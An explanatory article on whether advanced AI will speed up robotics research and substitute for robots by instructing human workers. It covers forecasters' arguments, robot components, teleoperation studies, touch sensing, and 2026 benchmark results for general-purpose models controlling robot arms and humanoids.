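# Advanced AI as an accelerator of robotics research and a substitute for robots

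## The argument and the robotics it depends on

Robotics is the branch of engineering that builds machines able to sense their surroundings and move things in them. Factories have used robot arms for more than half a century, mostly for motions that an engineer programmed in advance, such as making the same weld in the same spot. Nobody yet sells a dependable general-purpose robot, one that could enter an unfamiliar kitchen or workshop and do what a person does there.

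Advanced AI bears on that gap in two ways. It may speed up the research that would close it. It may also stand in for the missing robots, since an AI that can see through a phone's camera can tell a person what to do with their hands. Forecasters who expect AI to transform the economy often join the two ideas into a single argument:

1. AI systems come to do research with little human help. They form hypotheses, write code, run experiments and interpret the results (automated research).
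2. Controlling a robot and designing one are research problems, so automated research can solve them.
3. Capable robots therefore follow soon after automated research.
4. Until there are enough of those robots, AI gets physical work done by instructing human workers.

Premise 3 is really a conclusion from the two before it, and most of the dispute is over whether it follows.

### Who argues for it, and who doubts it

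Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, set out the whole argument in 2024 in *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the cognitive work people do.) He argues for premise 1 on the ground that AI researchers do their job at a computer, where they read the literature, think of a question, code the experiment, interpret the result and start again. AI already does some of the coding, which is a large part of research but not all of it. By mid-2026 Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged, as Praveen Selvaraj and Ville Kuosmanen, who run the start-up Safe Robotics, note in SoTA Letters' *Accelerating Robotics at Software Speed*.

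In support of premise 2, Aschenbrenner calls robotics "primarily an ML [machine learning] algorithms problem". Robots have no store of recorded movements comparable to the internet text that language models learned from, and he expects automated researchers to find training methods that make up for the lack. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has long worked on AI forecasting, had made a similar case on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023. In his account, AI researchers first make the learning algorithms more efficient, then test in simulation, then run many robots at once to collect whatever data is still missing.

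Advanced AI could lead to capable robots sooner by making much of the robotics research unnecessary. Damon Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reasons that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, because remote work as a whole already demands real-time control, spatial reasoning and physical prediction. People already learn to operate unfamiliar machines quickly, and Binder writes in *The AI industrial explosion, part 5* that they become passable within a few hours and proficient within months. But he adds that today's systems are not close to doing every remote job, and that his attempts to automate his own have failed.

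Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, described the sequence of events behind premise 3 to 80,000 Hours. In his account, companies automate AI research and reach superintelligence while the outside world still looks much as it did. They then run into physical limits and need machines that can act in the physical world, whether they want money, military strength or something else. He expects learning to operate the robots to go very fast and manufacturing them to take longer. An 80,000 Hours article, *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, gives the economic motive: digital scientists would soon run short of useful work they could do without physical action, and robotics would become the most profitable business in the world.

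Premise 4 also comes from Shulman and Kokotajlo, who both picture untrained workers taking directions from an AI through a smartphone. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025) makes such labour the first stage of the industrial explosion they hypothesise, in which automated factories and robots build more of themselves at an accelerating rate. This premise is separate from the others. It could hold even if robots took decades, and it could fail even if robots came quickly, since workers or regulators might refuse.

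The sceptics mostly leave premise 1 alone and go for the step to premise 3.

- Feedback from the real world is slow and expensive: Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* makes the point that a computer is all one needs to test a better AI researcher, whereas a better robot algorithm has to prove itself on a robot, and a better robot body has to wait for prototypes and manufacturing.
- Robotics has no self-feeding loop, Selvaraj and Kuosmanen argue in SoTA Letters, because a robot that moves objects around neither designs nor trains its successor.
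- A prototype is a long way from a product, in the view of the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who debated Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluator METR: robots also have to become cheap, durable and easy to repair (Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*).
- Forecasters have thought hard about how capable AI will get and very little about how hard each particular technology is to build, according to Denain and Ho (2026), in *The missing half of AI futurism debates*.

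Selvaraj and Kuosmanen sell remote access to a fleet of test robots, so they stand to gain if physical testing is the bottleneck. Their point about loops also holds only while robots aren't used in robot factories, and Davidson and Hadshar expect that to change.

The objection about feedback is stronger because it uses Aschenbrenner's own reasoning against him. He thinks AI research will be automated early because it can be "fully virtual" work, free of real-world bottlenecks. Robotics research is not fully virtual, so fast progress in AI research is weak evidence that robotics will progress as fast. Aschenbrenner partly concedes this in Situational Awareness. He allows for physical testing that runs slower than simulation and for time to ramp up production, and expects a delay of a few years at most. The length of the delay would depend on how much of robotics happens outside a computer.

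### The parts of a robot

A one-armed robot on a wheeled base might be standing at an open dishwasher when someone asks it to put a cup from the counter in the top rack.

The robot's **sensors** include cameras on the head and wrist, which supply images of the cup and the rack. An encoder in each joint measures the joint's angle, which lets the robot track its own posture (proprioception). Some robots add lidar, which measures distances with laser light. A few have touch sensors in the fingertips, but most designs rely heavily on cameras because they are cheap and good.

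The **policy** is the program or neural network that turns those readings into movements. From the images, the joint angles and the instruction, it produces a command such as "hand two centimetres to the left, one down, gripper open", then repeats the process a moment later with new readings. Engineers used to write policies by hand, with one module to locate the cup, another to plan a path around the rack and a third to follow the path. Many newer policies are a single trained network. A network large enough to interpret "top rack" is often too slow to control a hand that is touching crockery, so designers pair slower, high-level reasoning with fast movement control. In *The AI industrial explosion, part 5*, Binder names Physical Intelligence's π0, Google's Gemini Robotics and Figure's Helix as systems that combine the two.

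What comes out of the policy is usually a target position, and a motor cannot run on a target position. The **low-level controller** bridges the gap. Hundreds or thousands of times a second it compares where each joint is with where it ought to be and computes a torque, or twisting force. A common and very simple rule is:

torque = stiffness × (target angle − measured angle) − damping × joint speed

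The stiffness term pulls the joint towards its target like a spring, and the damping term stops it from overshooting and wobbling. Both values are compromises. High stiffness, for example, makes the arm accurate, but if the policy has estimated the rack's position a centimetre too low, the arm will push the cup down into the prongs with all its force. An arm with low stiffness yields on contact but sags under the cup's weight.

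**Actuators** produce the torque that moves a robot's joints. In most current robots, each actuator is an electric motor with a gearbox. Small motors spin fast but produce little torque. A 100 to 1 gearbox makes the joint turn a hundred times slower than the motor and, ignoring friction, with a hundred times the torque. It also multiplies the motor's inertia, as felt at the joint, by ten thousand, the square of the gear ratio. Heavily geared arms are therefore strong but do not give when they bump into something, which makes them harder to use in tight spaces such as the inside of a dishwasher.

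The **hand** is last in the chain. It may be a two-fingered gripper that opens and closes, or a five-fingered device with a dozen or more actuators. A gripper is enough for the cup. It has to squeeze hard enough to keep wet china from slipping, but gently enough not to chip the rim. A robot without touch sensors can't feel the cup start to slip, as a person can, so it has to infer this from the camera image or the current in the motor. Shulman said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that hands were probably the scarcest part of the machine, partly because the software wasn't good enough to make them worth producing in quantity.

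When the cup's foot catches on a prong, the images and joint readings change, the policy outputs a correction, and the cycle repeats. If the cup falls to the floor, the cause may be in any part of the system: glare on the lens, a badly trained policy, a controller set too stiff, a worn gear, or a slippery fingertip.

### How a robot learns a task

A handful of methods account for most robot learning, and developers mix them freely.

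In teleoperation, a person controls a robot, from nearby or far away. For example, an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset has used NEO, a humanoid robot made by the company 1X, to load a dishwasher. The task relies on the operator's skill, but the robot can record its sensor readings and the operator's commands at each instant.

Developers use those recordings for imitation learning. They have the operator do the task many times, then train a network to output the command the operator gave when the readings were similar. But the network's mistakes add up. If the robot's hand drifts slightly off course, it soon reaches a position the operator never went to, so the recordings contain no example of what to do there. Developers therefore collect more varied recordings, including ones in which the operator recovers from a bad start.

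A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Developers usually start with a model already trained on images and text from the web, so it can tell a cup from a bowl before it has seen any robot data. They then train it on robot recordings from many tasks, and sometimes from many robots.

In reinforcement learning, the robot learns from its own attempts. Each attempt earns a numerical reward, say 1 if the cup ends upright in the rack and 0 otherwise, and training adjusts the policy to increase the expected reward. This takes a great many attempts, and most of the early ones fail. A robot's failed attempt takes minutes and occasionally breaks a cup, whereas a language model's failed attempt at a maths problem uses only a little computing time.

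Simulation is the obvious alternative to training on physical robots. A simulator is a program that computes how objects move and collide, and often what the robot's cameras would see. Thousands of simulated robots can practise at once, faster than real time, without breaking anything. But simulators tend to model contact and soft materials inaccurately, so a policy that does well in simulation may do worse on the real machine. Researchers call this loss of performance the simulation-to-reality gap.

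### The development cycle

A team that wants its robot to load dishwashers goes round a loop, and only some of the loop lies inside a computer.

| Step | For the cup | Where it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Collect data | An operator guides the arm through many placements | World |
| Build a simulation | An engineer models the rack, the cups and the arm | Computer, with measurements from the world |
| Train | The network learns from recordings or simulated attempts | Computer |
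| Test on hardware | The robot makes repeated attempts; someone takes the cup out each time | World |
| Diagnose | Engineers go through video and logs, then inspect the gripper | Both |
| Change the software | New training data, a new reward, a bug fix | Computer |
| Change the body | A softer fingertip, a different motor | Design in a computer; making and fitting in the world |
| Repeat | | |

Keeping the robot working has no row of its own because the job never stops. Selvaraj and Kuosmanen stress in SoTA Letters that a research robot has hundreds of moving parts and runs only while all of them work. If a robot has 200 such parts and each fails on average once in 10,000 hours, something breaks about every 50 hours. The team then has to wait for the repair, and they give the example of a burned-out motor whose replacement is two weeks away. They say it takes days or weeks to get a result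 on real robots for a new version of a policy, because a person has to run every trial and reset the scene afterwards. They expect this bottleneck to get worse as policies improve, since further gains will have to come from reinforcement learning on physical fleets.

A small calculation shows what is at stake for premise 3. Suppose one trip round the loop takes C days of computer work and W days of physical work, the team needs r trips, and AI makes the computer work s times faster. The project then takes

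r × (C/s + W) days.

If each cycle takes three days of computer work and four days of physical work, even infinitely fast AI would only shorten it from seven days to four, a 1.75x speed-up. Aschenbrenner describes the same effect in AI research, where automating 70% of a job makes the remaining 30% the bottleneck.

But AI could also change factors other than s. Better-chosen experiments would lower r, and even Inference Magazine's sceptical essay expects very good AI to reduce the number of iterations, though not to zero. A simulator accurate enough to trust would replace physical trials of policies, and perhaps of robot bodies too. A larger fleet would shorten W by running the remaining trials in parallel, but there would be more robots to buy and repair. It would not shorten lead time, the wait between ordering a part and receiving it, because getting a new type of motor for ten arms takes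 at least as long as getting it for one.

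## What limits robots: algorithms, data or hardware

When a robot drops a cup at the dishwasher, the fault may lie in its policy, the recordings used to train that policy, or its hand. Forecasts of how much AI will speed up robotics depend on which of these is usually at fault, because AI research helps most with algorithms, which an automated researcher can write and train on a computer. It helps less with data, which people or robots have to record in real time, and least with hardware, which engineers have to build and wear out to learn how well it works.

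Roboticists disagree about what limits robots. Eric Jang, who joined the humanoid maker 1X to lead its AI work, wrote in 2024 that "The hardware is ready", and he expected general-purpose robots at about the same time as AGI without a body. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to do people's manual jobs within decades. Ajeya Cotra, in her debate with Timothy B. Lee, asked whether today's humanoids have bad bodies or bad brains. She leaned towards brains, but the two did not settle the question.

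### The teleoperation test

One way to test whether hardware limits a robot is to have a person control it in place of its policy. If a skilled operator can load a dishwasher this way, the robot's motors, hand and sensors are good enough for that job, and the robot needs a better policy.

A commenter on Inference Magazine's sceptical essay used this to make a forecast much like Binder's. The commenter argued that after an intelligence explosion (a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI ability), AI should be at least as good as people at piloting an unfamiliar robot, so getting robots to work autonomously would be no harder than getting them to work under remote human control.

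Suppose an AI were cheap to run and could operate a given robot as well as an ordinary person with the same hours of practice, sensors and common sense. According to one answer in the forum thread *Are robotics bottlenecked on hardware or software?*, making such robots would immediately become hugely profitable, and there would be billions of them within a few years.

The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes applies similar reasoning to cost in a comment on the Spectech Newsletter. He argues that the price of an autonomous robot overstates the cost of its body, because robot companies spend heavily on algorithms and recover the money from a small number of machines. The price of a teleoperated robot is a better guide. His examples are weak, as he partly admits: a home robot at under $10 a day that may be vaporware, and an industrial one at a reported $5,000 a month that its maker may have discontinued.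 A better example, from a comment in the thread *How quickly could robots scale up*, is a student-built robot with about $30,000 of parts. In a video, its operator uses it to vacuum, empty a dishwasher, fold laundry and make a bed.

The commenter's argument under the Inference essay is partly true by definition, since an AI worse than people at piloting robots would not count as the product of a true intelligence explosion. It leaves open when an AI that pilots robots at least as well as people will exist, and how much work that AI could do with the robots available at the time.

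A successful teleoperation test is strong evidence, but only about the task tested. It doesn't show that the robot would last. Lee imagines a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week, which an afternoon's demonstration wouldn't reveal. If the operator stood in the same room and watched the task directly, the test also doesn't show that the robot's own cameras are good enough. A failed test is weaker evidence, because the fault may be in the headset or joystick.

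An economic objection to the claim that present robots are very capable is that teleoperated robots are still rare, even though firms could hire remote operators in low-wage countries to run them. The slowness of teleoperation could explain this. If an operator earns $5 an hour and takes seven times as long through the robot as by hand, an hour's worth of ordinary manual work costs $35 in wages, excluding the cost of the robot. An equally slow AI that cost $1 an hour to run would reduce the $35 to $7.

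### How much slower people are through a robot

A factor of seven is realistic. *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared bare hands with four ways of controlling the same pair of robot arms, with 40 attempts by each method at each of ten everyday tasks. The arms had two-fingered grippers for four tasks and a five-fingered hand for the other six. One interface used virtual reality, and the other three used leader arms, which are copies of the robot's arms that the operator moves and the robot follows. In the best system, the leader arms also pushed back when a learned model predicted that the operator was about to fail.

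| Task | Bare hands | Virtual reality | Leader arms with force feedback and learned guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take a pen from a holder and uncap it | 7 s (40/40) | 52 s (33/40) | 31 s (40/40) |
| Pour water between cups | 12 s (40/40) | 104 s (34/40) | 78 s (40/40) |
| Fold a small towel | 22 s (40/40) | 234 s (31/40) | 157 s (39/40) |
| Pass a cup from one arm to the other | 8 s (40/40) | 98 s (34/40) | 60 s (40/40) |
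| Pick up a spoon | 19 s (40/40) | 328 s (28/40) | 174 s (38/40) |
| Scoop rice | 11 s (39/40) | 74 s (29/40) | 41 s (39/40) |

Over all ten tasks, operators of the best system succeeded 394 times out of 400, against 397 with bare hands. So these robots can do these jobs, but very slowly. In successful attempts, the best system took between 3.7 and 9.2 times as long as bare hands, and virtual reality took up to 17 times as long. Each arm can carry only 3.5 kg, but none of the tasks needed much strength.

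Much of the difficulty came from the interface. Operators controlling the same arms through virtual reality succeeded in 309 of 400 attempts. With leader arms that relayed force but gave no learned guidance, the number rose to 360. Zhou and colleagues report that operators without force feedback often triggered emergency stops because they had pushed the robot too hard against something.

*A Controlled Comparison of Manual and Teleoperated Intraocular Instrument Motion* (Hoxha, Imamovic and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of the tool from that of the controls more cleanly. Sixteen people, three of them retinal surgeons, steered an instrument to five targets in a simulated eye, both by hand and through a robot that held the same instrument. Some started by hand and others with the robot. Everyone reached all five targets both ways without injuring the retina or the lens, but took three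 times as long with the robot. Clumsy robot fingers can't explain the delay, because the instrument was the same. Part of the delay came from a speed limit the researchers set, and part from inexperience, since people were still getting faster after four trials.

Better controls can save operators a lot of time. In *Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring* (2026), operators took 47.7 seconds to move each rock with a joystick, but 18.4 seconds with a system that used their gaze and took over part of the control. Most of the time saved was in grasping, which fell from 27.8 seconds to 6.6.

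An interface can make a capable robot look incapable. *DexDirect* (2026) gave ten people the same amount of time with each of several methods of recording demonstrations. They achieved 28 successes with AnyTeleop, a vision-based teleoperation system, and 481 when they held the robot's arm and guided it directly. No attempt to type on a keyboard or wipe a whiteboard succeeded through AnyTeleop, but 71% of typing attempts worked with direct guidance. AnyTeleop's delayed response spoiled quick key presses, and people had difficulty judging how far the robot's hand was from the board.

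*DEX-Mouse* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Operators did better with the robot hand attached to them than when they controlled it remotely, and the difference was largest on tasks that needed precise contact, such as fitting a peg into a hole.

An AI pilot would avoid some of these handicaps because it would not need a headset and could read the robot's joint and motor signals directly. *DexTeleop-0* (2026) suggests that using such signals helps. It kept the operator's commands the same but let software adjust the fingers in response to touch sensors or motor current. Success was highest with these corrections in all six combinations of hand and task, although in a separate user study novices did worse at inserting a peg with them. A human operator's score is therefore a lower bound on what the hardware can do, and the true limit may be much higher.

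Artificial hands do seem to cause some of the delay. In *Watch, Learn, Assist* (2026), people using a prosthetic hand and their own intact hand took about 19 seconds to pour, compared with 6.4 with bare hands, and were slower at every other task too. They weren't using a remote camera or headset. But a learned policy helped control the prosthesis, so the software may also have slowed them down.

Robots controlled by autonomous policies are about as slow as those controlled by human operators. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) report that autonomous robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people. The robots and tasks differ, but the similarity suggests that if a human operator can't make the hardware fast, a better policy may not either. Rivière and Denain don't regard speed as the main obstacle to using robots, because a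 robot can work 20 hours a day. At a fifth of human speed, however, that equals only four hours of human work, half an ordinary shift. This would be enough for a household whose owners are out all day, but would be hard to sell to a factory that pays for floor space.

### Hands and touch

The argument that current hardware limits robots is mainly about their hands. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including roughly 1,000 in each fingertip. Inference Magazine compares this with one robot hand that has 17 touch sensors and another that has 94. It also notes that an average man can lift about 20 kg with each hand, whereas NASA's Robonaut 2 hand could carry 9 kg and the Shadow dexterous hand 4 kg.

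Those figures are dated (NASA unveiled Robonaut 2 in 2010), and touch sensors have since spread to commercial humanoids. Counting sensors is also a crude way to compare hands, because a robot need not do a job the way a person does. Robots can already be strong. Rivière and Denain note that Boston Dynamics' warehouse robot, Stretch, unloads heavy cardboard boxes, apparently faster than a person. But engineers find it hard to fit strength, delicacy and durability into something the size of a hand. Brooks says nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial work, and that the two-jawed gripper of the 1960s is still the dominant robot hand.

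His main argument, though, is about touch, and it concerns data as much as hardware. Companies such as Figure and Tesla hope to train humanoids on huge quantities of video of people using their hands, much as language models learned from text. Brooks replies that machine learning's earlier successes relied on more human engineering than is apparent. Speech recognition used ways of breaking up sound that engineers had developed for the telephone network, image recognition used network structures modelled on the visual cortex, and language models used written language, already divided into tokens. In each case people had long known how to record the signal and send it to someone else who could make sense of it. Nobody can yet do that for touch. A video of someone buttoning a shirt leaves out most of what the fingers felt, and collecting more videos would not supply the missing information.

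He describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University to show how much touch matters. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, her fingertips are anaesthetised and she takes four times as long, fumbling and dropping a match before she lights one.

This demonstration involved only one person and one task, but it is close to an ideal test of hardware, because the brain stays the same and only the sensors change. It supports Brooks less than he suggests, because she still lit the match. Losing touch at the fingertips slowed her down, and teleoperators, too, mainly lose time. But she could still feel forces through her muscles and the rest of her hand, and many robots have nothing equivalent.

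The roboticist Chris Paxton disagrees with Brooks in *Are Humanoid Robots Ready for the Real World?* (2025). He says everyone in the field already knows that touch matters, and points to the touch sensors in the hands of Figure's latest humanoid. 1X's NEO appears to have none, but it can estimate force from the tendons that move its joints. A wrist camera can provide much of the same information by showing how an object deforms as the fingers close on it. Paxton concedes that touch is hard to relay to a teleoperator, so demonstrations will make poor use of it. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because a robot that learns from its own attempts can use its sensors whether or not a teleoperator could feel what they detect.

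Robots have gone further without touch than one would expect from Brooks's argument. Physical Intelligence, a robot-learning company, has shown a robot putting a key in a lock and turning it with no force sensing, and Google DeepMind has shown one lacing a shoe. Both robots were four or five times slower than a person, and neither company showed its robot handling a different lock or shoe.

The tasks chosen for demonstrations also make camera-based training look better than it is. Benjie Holson, a colleague of Brooks, estimates from videos that robots trained by teleoperation have a precision of one to three centimetres and little control of their fingers beyond opening and closing them, which is enough to fold a towel. Holson has proposed a humanoid "Olympics" of chores that an eight-year-old can do, such as hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out. Physical Intelligence attempted some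 of these tasks and averaged about 52% success.

Brooks's timescale is the weakest part of his case. He expects the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away, but he bases this on his own general rule about how long robotics takes rather than on an estimate for touch sensing. He also has a commercial interest, because he runs a company that sells wheeled warehouse robots. So does Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, who told journalists in March 2025 that the problem was a few years from being solved, according to Scientific American.

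### Changing the model or the data

Teleoperation separates control problems from hardware problems, but it doesn't show whether poor control comes from the algorithm or the data. To find out, a developer has to keep the robot the same and change only the algorithm or only the data.

Suppose a policy places 50 of 100 cups in a rack, an operator controlling the same robot places 90, and a person using bare hands places all 100. Better control could then prevent at least 40 of the policy's 50 failures. The other ten might come from the robot's hand, the sensors or the operator's headset. If the developers then train a different model on the same recordings and it places 70 cups, the old algorithm caused at least 20 of the failures. If the new model also placed 50, they would learn much less, because the two models might share a weakness.

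In practice, a new model nearly always comes with new training data. The Toyota Research Institute compared a model pretrained on many tasks with models trained on one task each, across 1,800 real attempts and 47,000 simulated ones. Rivière and Denain report that the pretrained model did as well or better on nearly all tasks. It had also learned from a much wider set of examples, so its success doesn't show that the single-task models were limited by their algorithm. The same problem arises when researchers use a general-purpose model to control a robot, because the model has already been trained on a large share of the internet. Such a trial can still rule out hardware as the cause of any failures that the new model eliminates.

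The other experiment keeps the model fixed and adds recordings. If the success rate is still rising when the recordings run out, more of them would help. Data might not be the only limit, though, because a better algorithm might have learned as much from a tenth as many recordings. If the success rate levels off, the model may be too small, the robot's hand may not be capable of more, or the recordings may lack something the task requires. If Brooks is right, video alone will lack something required by any task that depends on touch. Physical Intelligence used less than nine hours of task-specific data for most of its Olympic tasks. Training the same robots on ninety hours would be a fair test of how much of the 48% shortfall was due to a lack of data.

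Both experiments can also mislead if the test scene matches the training scene. Rivière and Denain consider transfer to new objects and places the main bottleneck, and most demonstrations don't test it. When NEO's policy fails in a home, 1X plans to have a remote operator take over the same robot, work out how to do the task, and record demonstrations for the policy to learn from. This plan makes sense only if a person can operate the robot successfully in an unfamiliar kitchen where the policy can't yet do so.

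## General-purpose AI models controlling robots directly

In the teleoperation test, a person controls the robot in place of its policy. Since September 2026, researchers have been able to use a general-purpose AI model in that role instead. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists results in mathematics, coding, cybersecurity and computer use but no robotics benchmark. A week later, an OpenAI employee, Thijs Simonian, connected the model to a cheap robot arm and a set of brushes and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, considered the fifth attempt startlingly good.

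Research groups soon ran thousands of scored trials, which provide stronger evidence than a single painting. These trials are the most direct evidence so far on Binder's idea that an AI able to do remote work could simply operate a robot.

### From planner to pilot

Language models had been used with robots before, mostly as planners. In Google's SayCan (2022), a language model broke a job such as cleaning up a spill into steps like fetching a rag, and separate software had to produce the movements, which turned out to be the harder part. In 2023 Google researchers made RT-2, the first VLA, by taking a model that could already interpret images and training it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations. As Williams recounts, its largest version had 55 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), ran on four chips outside the robot and produced only one to three commands a second.

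General-purpose models without such training controlled robots poorly until very recently. When Anthropic tested several in mid-2026, they mostly failed when they had to control the joints directly, though they could do real tasks by supervising a pretrained controller. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that these models completed between 0 and 5.5% of one standard set of simulated tasks.

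### How the model drives an arm

In Zhang and colleagues' set-up, GPT-6 Astra controls two simulated arms with grippers and might be asked to pick up a pair of scissors.

1. The software sends the model the instruction, one image from a head camera and one from each wrist, and the current position, angle and opening of both grippers. It sends no depth measurements, so the model has to estimate distances from the pictures.
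2. The model reasons in text about where the scissors are and which arm is closer.
3. It returns a target for the gripper, for example "right hand 12 cm further forward, pointing straight down, open". There are 14 numbers it can set, seven for each arm.
4. Conventional software rejects the target if the arm can't reach it. Otherwise it works out the joint angles, plans a path and plays the path at 25 commands a second.
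5. The model receives new images and a report of how far the gripper ended up from the target. It then sends a correction, closes the gripper or gives up. It has 100 turns.

The fourth step relies on inverse kinematics, which is geometry and involves no learning. Take an arm with an upper part of length *a* and a forearm of length *b* that has to reach a point at distance *d* from the shoulder. The elbow must bend away from straight by an angle θ, where

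cos θ = (d² − a² − b²) / 2ab

If both parts are 30 cm long and the scissors are 40 cm away, θ is about 96 degrees. The arms in this test have six joints each, so the software solves a larger version of the same problem.

A VLA, by contrast, learns from robot recordings and produces movements at high frequency without stopping to write out its reasoning. Zhang and colleagues gave Astra no robot training, but it can detect when a movement has gone wrong and try something else. In eight scenes where it could pick up the object, it still succeeded in all eight after they turned the camera images upside down. When they shifted every movement by a random offset of about 10 cm, it succeeded in three.

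Another option is code-as-policy, in which the model writes a program beforehand and the robot runs it without further input from the model. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, compared this with live model control on a physical two-armed robot at the data company Toloka. The harder of his two tests had 20 scenes, each with three objects and two containers, and the robot had to put a named object in the right container. A program written by Astra succeeded in 30% of scenes, while Astra controlling the robot live succeeded in 90%. The program identified objects well but failed on awkward shapes such as clamps, because the model had to anticipate every shape when writing it.

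That drawback shrinks if the model can rewrite its program after each failure. Nvidia's ASPIRE system does this. With Astra writing the code, it reached 99% on the 80 simulated tasks of the LIBERO-Pro benchmark, according to ifeng's *英伟达开源机器人Harness！接入GPT-6 Astra一夜刷爆所有基准* (2026).

### Results in simulation

Nvidia tested Astra on RoboLab-120, a set of 120 simulated tasks that a robot arm carries out from spoken-style instructions. The model succeeded in 66.3% of attempts when it output movements directly, and in 74.8% when it ran inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which supplied tools and kept track of earlier moves. The best specialised policy on the same leaderboard scored 51.0%. Vague instructions had little effect on the performance of the Codex version, according to Huxiu's *2027年，不让通用模型控制机器人，不算前沿AI* (2026).

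*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) separately measured Astra at 57.1% with the standard budget and 69.2% with ten times that budget. The best VLA in that comparison scored 28.0%. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey from November, lists a newer record of 85.6%, set by a system in which Google's Gemini 4 Argon controlled the arm through Python code, with no ready-made skills for grasping or placing.

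General-purpose models lead this benchmark by a wide margin, though the exact figure depends heavily on the software around the model. The same survey describes a test of six leading models on ten longer tasks, in which the models could make only one gripper movement per turn and had no other help. They scored between 0% and 44%, with Astra scoring highest.

Nvidia reports that RoboLab's simulated rankings correlate strongly with those of RoboArena, which uses physical robots. This suggests that the simulated rankings are informative about real-world performance for the specialised policies that made up the leaderboard at the time. It is weaker evidence for a model that needs many seconds per move, because the simulator can pause until the model responds.

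Zhang and colleagues' results on the RoboDojo benchmark show more clearly what such a model is good at. They ran Astra 50 times on each of the benchmark's 42 tasks, for 2,100 trials. Its average success rate was 22.5%, higher than that of any of the 40 specialised policies on the public leaderboard. The table compares Astra with the two strongest of those policies.

| Type of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 | GalaxeaVLA |
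|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0% | 2.1% | 1.6% |
| Generalisation to varied scenes | 30.5% | 11.0% | 12.8% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% | 7.3% |
| Long sequences | 8.3% | 19.5% | 32.3% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% | 20.4% |
| Average | 22.5% | 19.3% | 14.9% |

Astra ranks first because of the open-ended tasks. Without them, it would average 20.4%, below DM0.5's 23.7%. It also had more information, because Zhang and colleagues gave it a written description of each task and its scoring, and nobody reran the specialised policies with that text.

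Astra's performance varied widely between tasks. It arranged blocks to solve an equation in 40% of trials, while no specialised policy scored above zero. It built a tower in only 2% of trials, against 78.7% for the best specialised policy, and in one recorded failure the arm knocked the tower over while reaching for the next block. It received no credit for any game of noughts and crosses, though it presumably knew the rules. In a mahjong task, it could identify the right tile but still failed all 50 trials.

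The comparison with GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, shows the link between AI progress and robotics most clearly. With the same interface, cameras and inverse kinematics, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 0.9% of trials, and Astra succeeded about 25 times as often. The gain came from a better general-purpose model, without any improvement by roboticists.

Demonstrations did not help Astra here, even though language models learn well from examples in their prompts. In 340 matched trials, it succeeded 78 times with no demonstration, 61 times after one in images and gripper positions, and 44 times after one in words. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Astra may have copied positions from the demonstration that were wrong for the new scene. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) reports that Astra did adapt its movements to demonstrations, but that the results depended heavily on how the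 researchers presented them.

A humanoid is harder to control than a pair of arms on a table. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) tested models on a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands, after an October trial with physical arms in the company's lab. Each model had five practice episodes per task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It was then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. Because models could reuse their own code, the scores reflect both live control and code-as-policy.

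GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra made no mistakes on a toy piano, on an abacus, or when fitting a part onto a cart that arrived by conveyor. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models together put five dishes in the rack. No model got any laundry into the washing machine. People have done these chores by operating real robots, but Artificial Analysis gives no score for a human operating this simulated one, so the simulated robot's hands may be part of the problem.

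### Results on physical robots

The evaluator Robocurve published its first results the day after Astra's release. It used two real robot arms and an interface much like the one above, with the model receiving three camera views and returning gripper targets. Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, compared with 8 of 20 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. It fitted a round puzzle piece into its recess in 2 of 20 attempts. Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) notes that Astra often found the piece, gripped the knob and carried it almost to the right place, but then couldn't get it in.

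Twenty attempts is a small sample, but it is enough to show a difference when the gap is this large. The 95% confidence interval is about 1% to 32% for 2 out of 20, and about 75% to nearly 100% for 19 out of 20.

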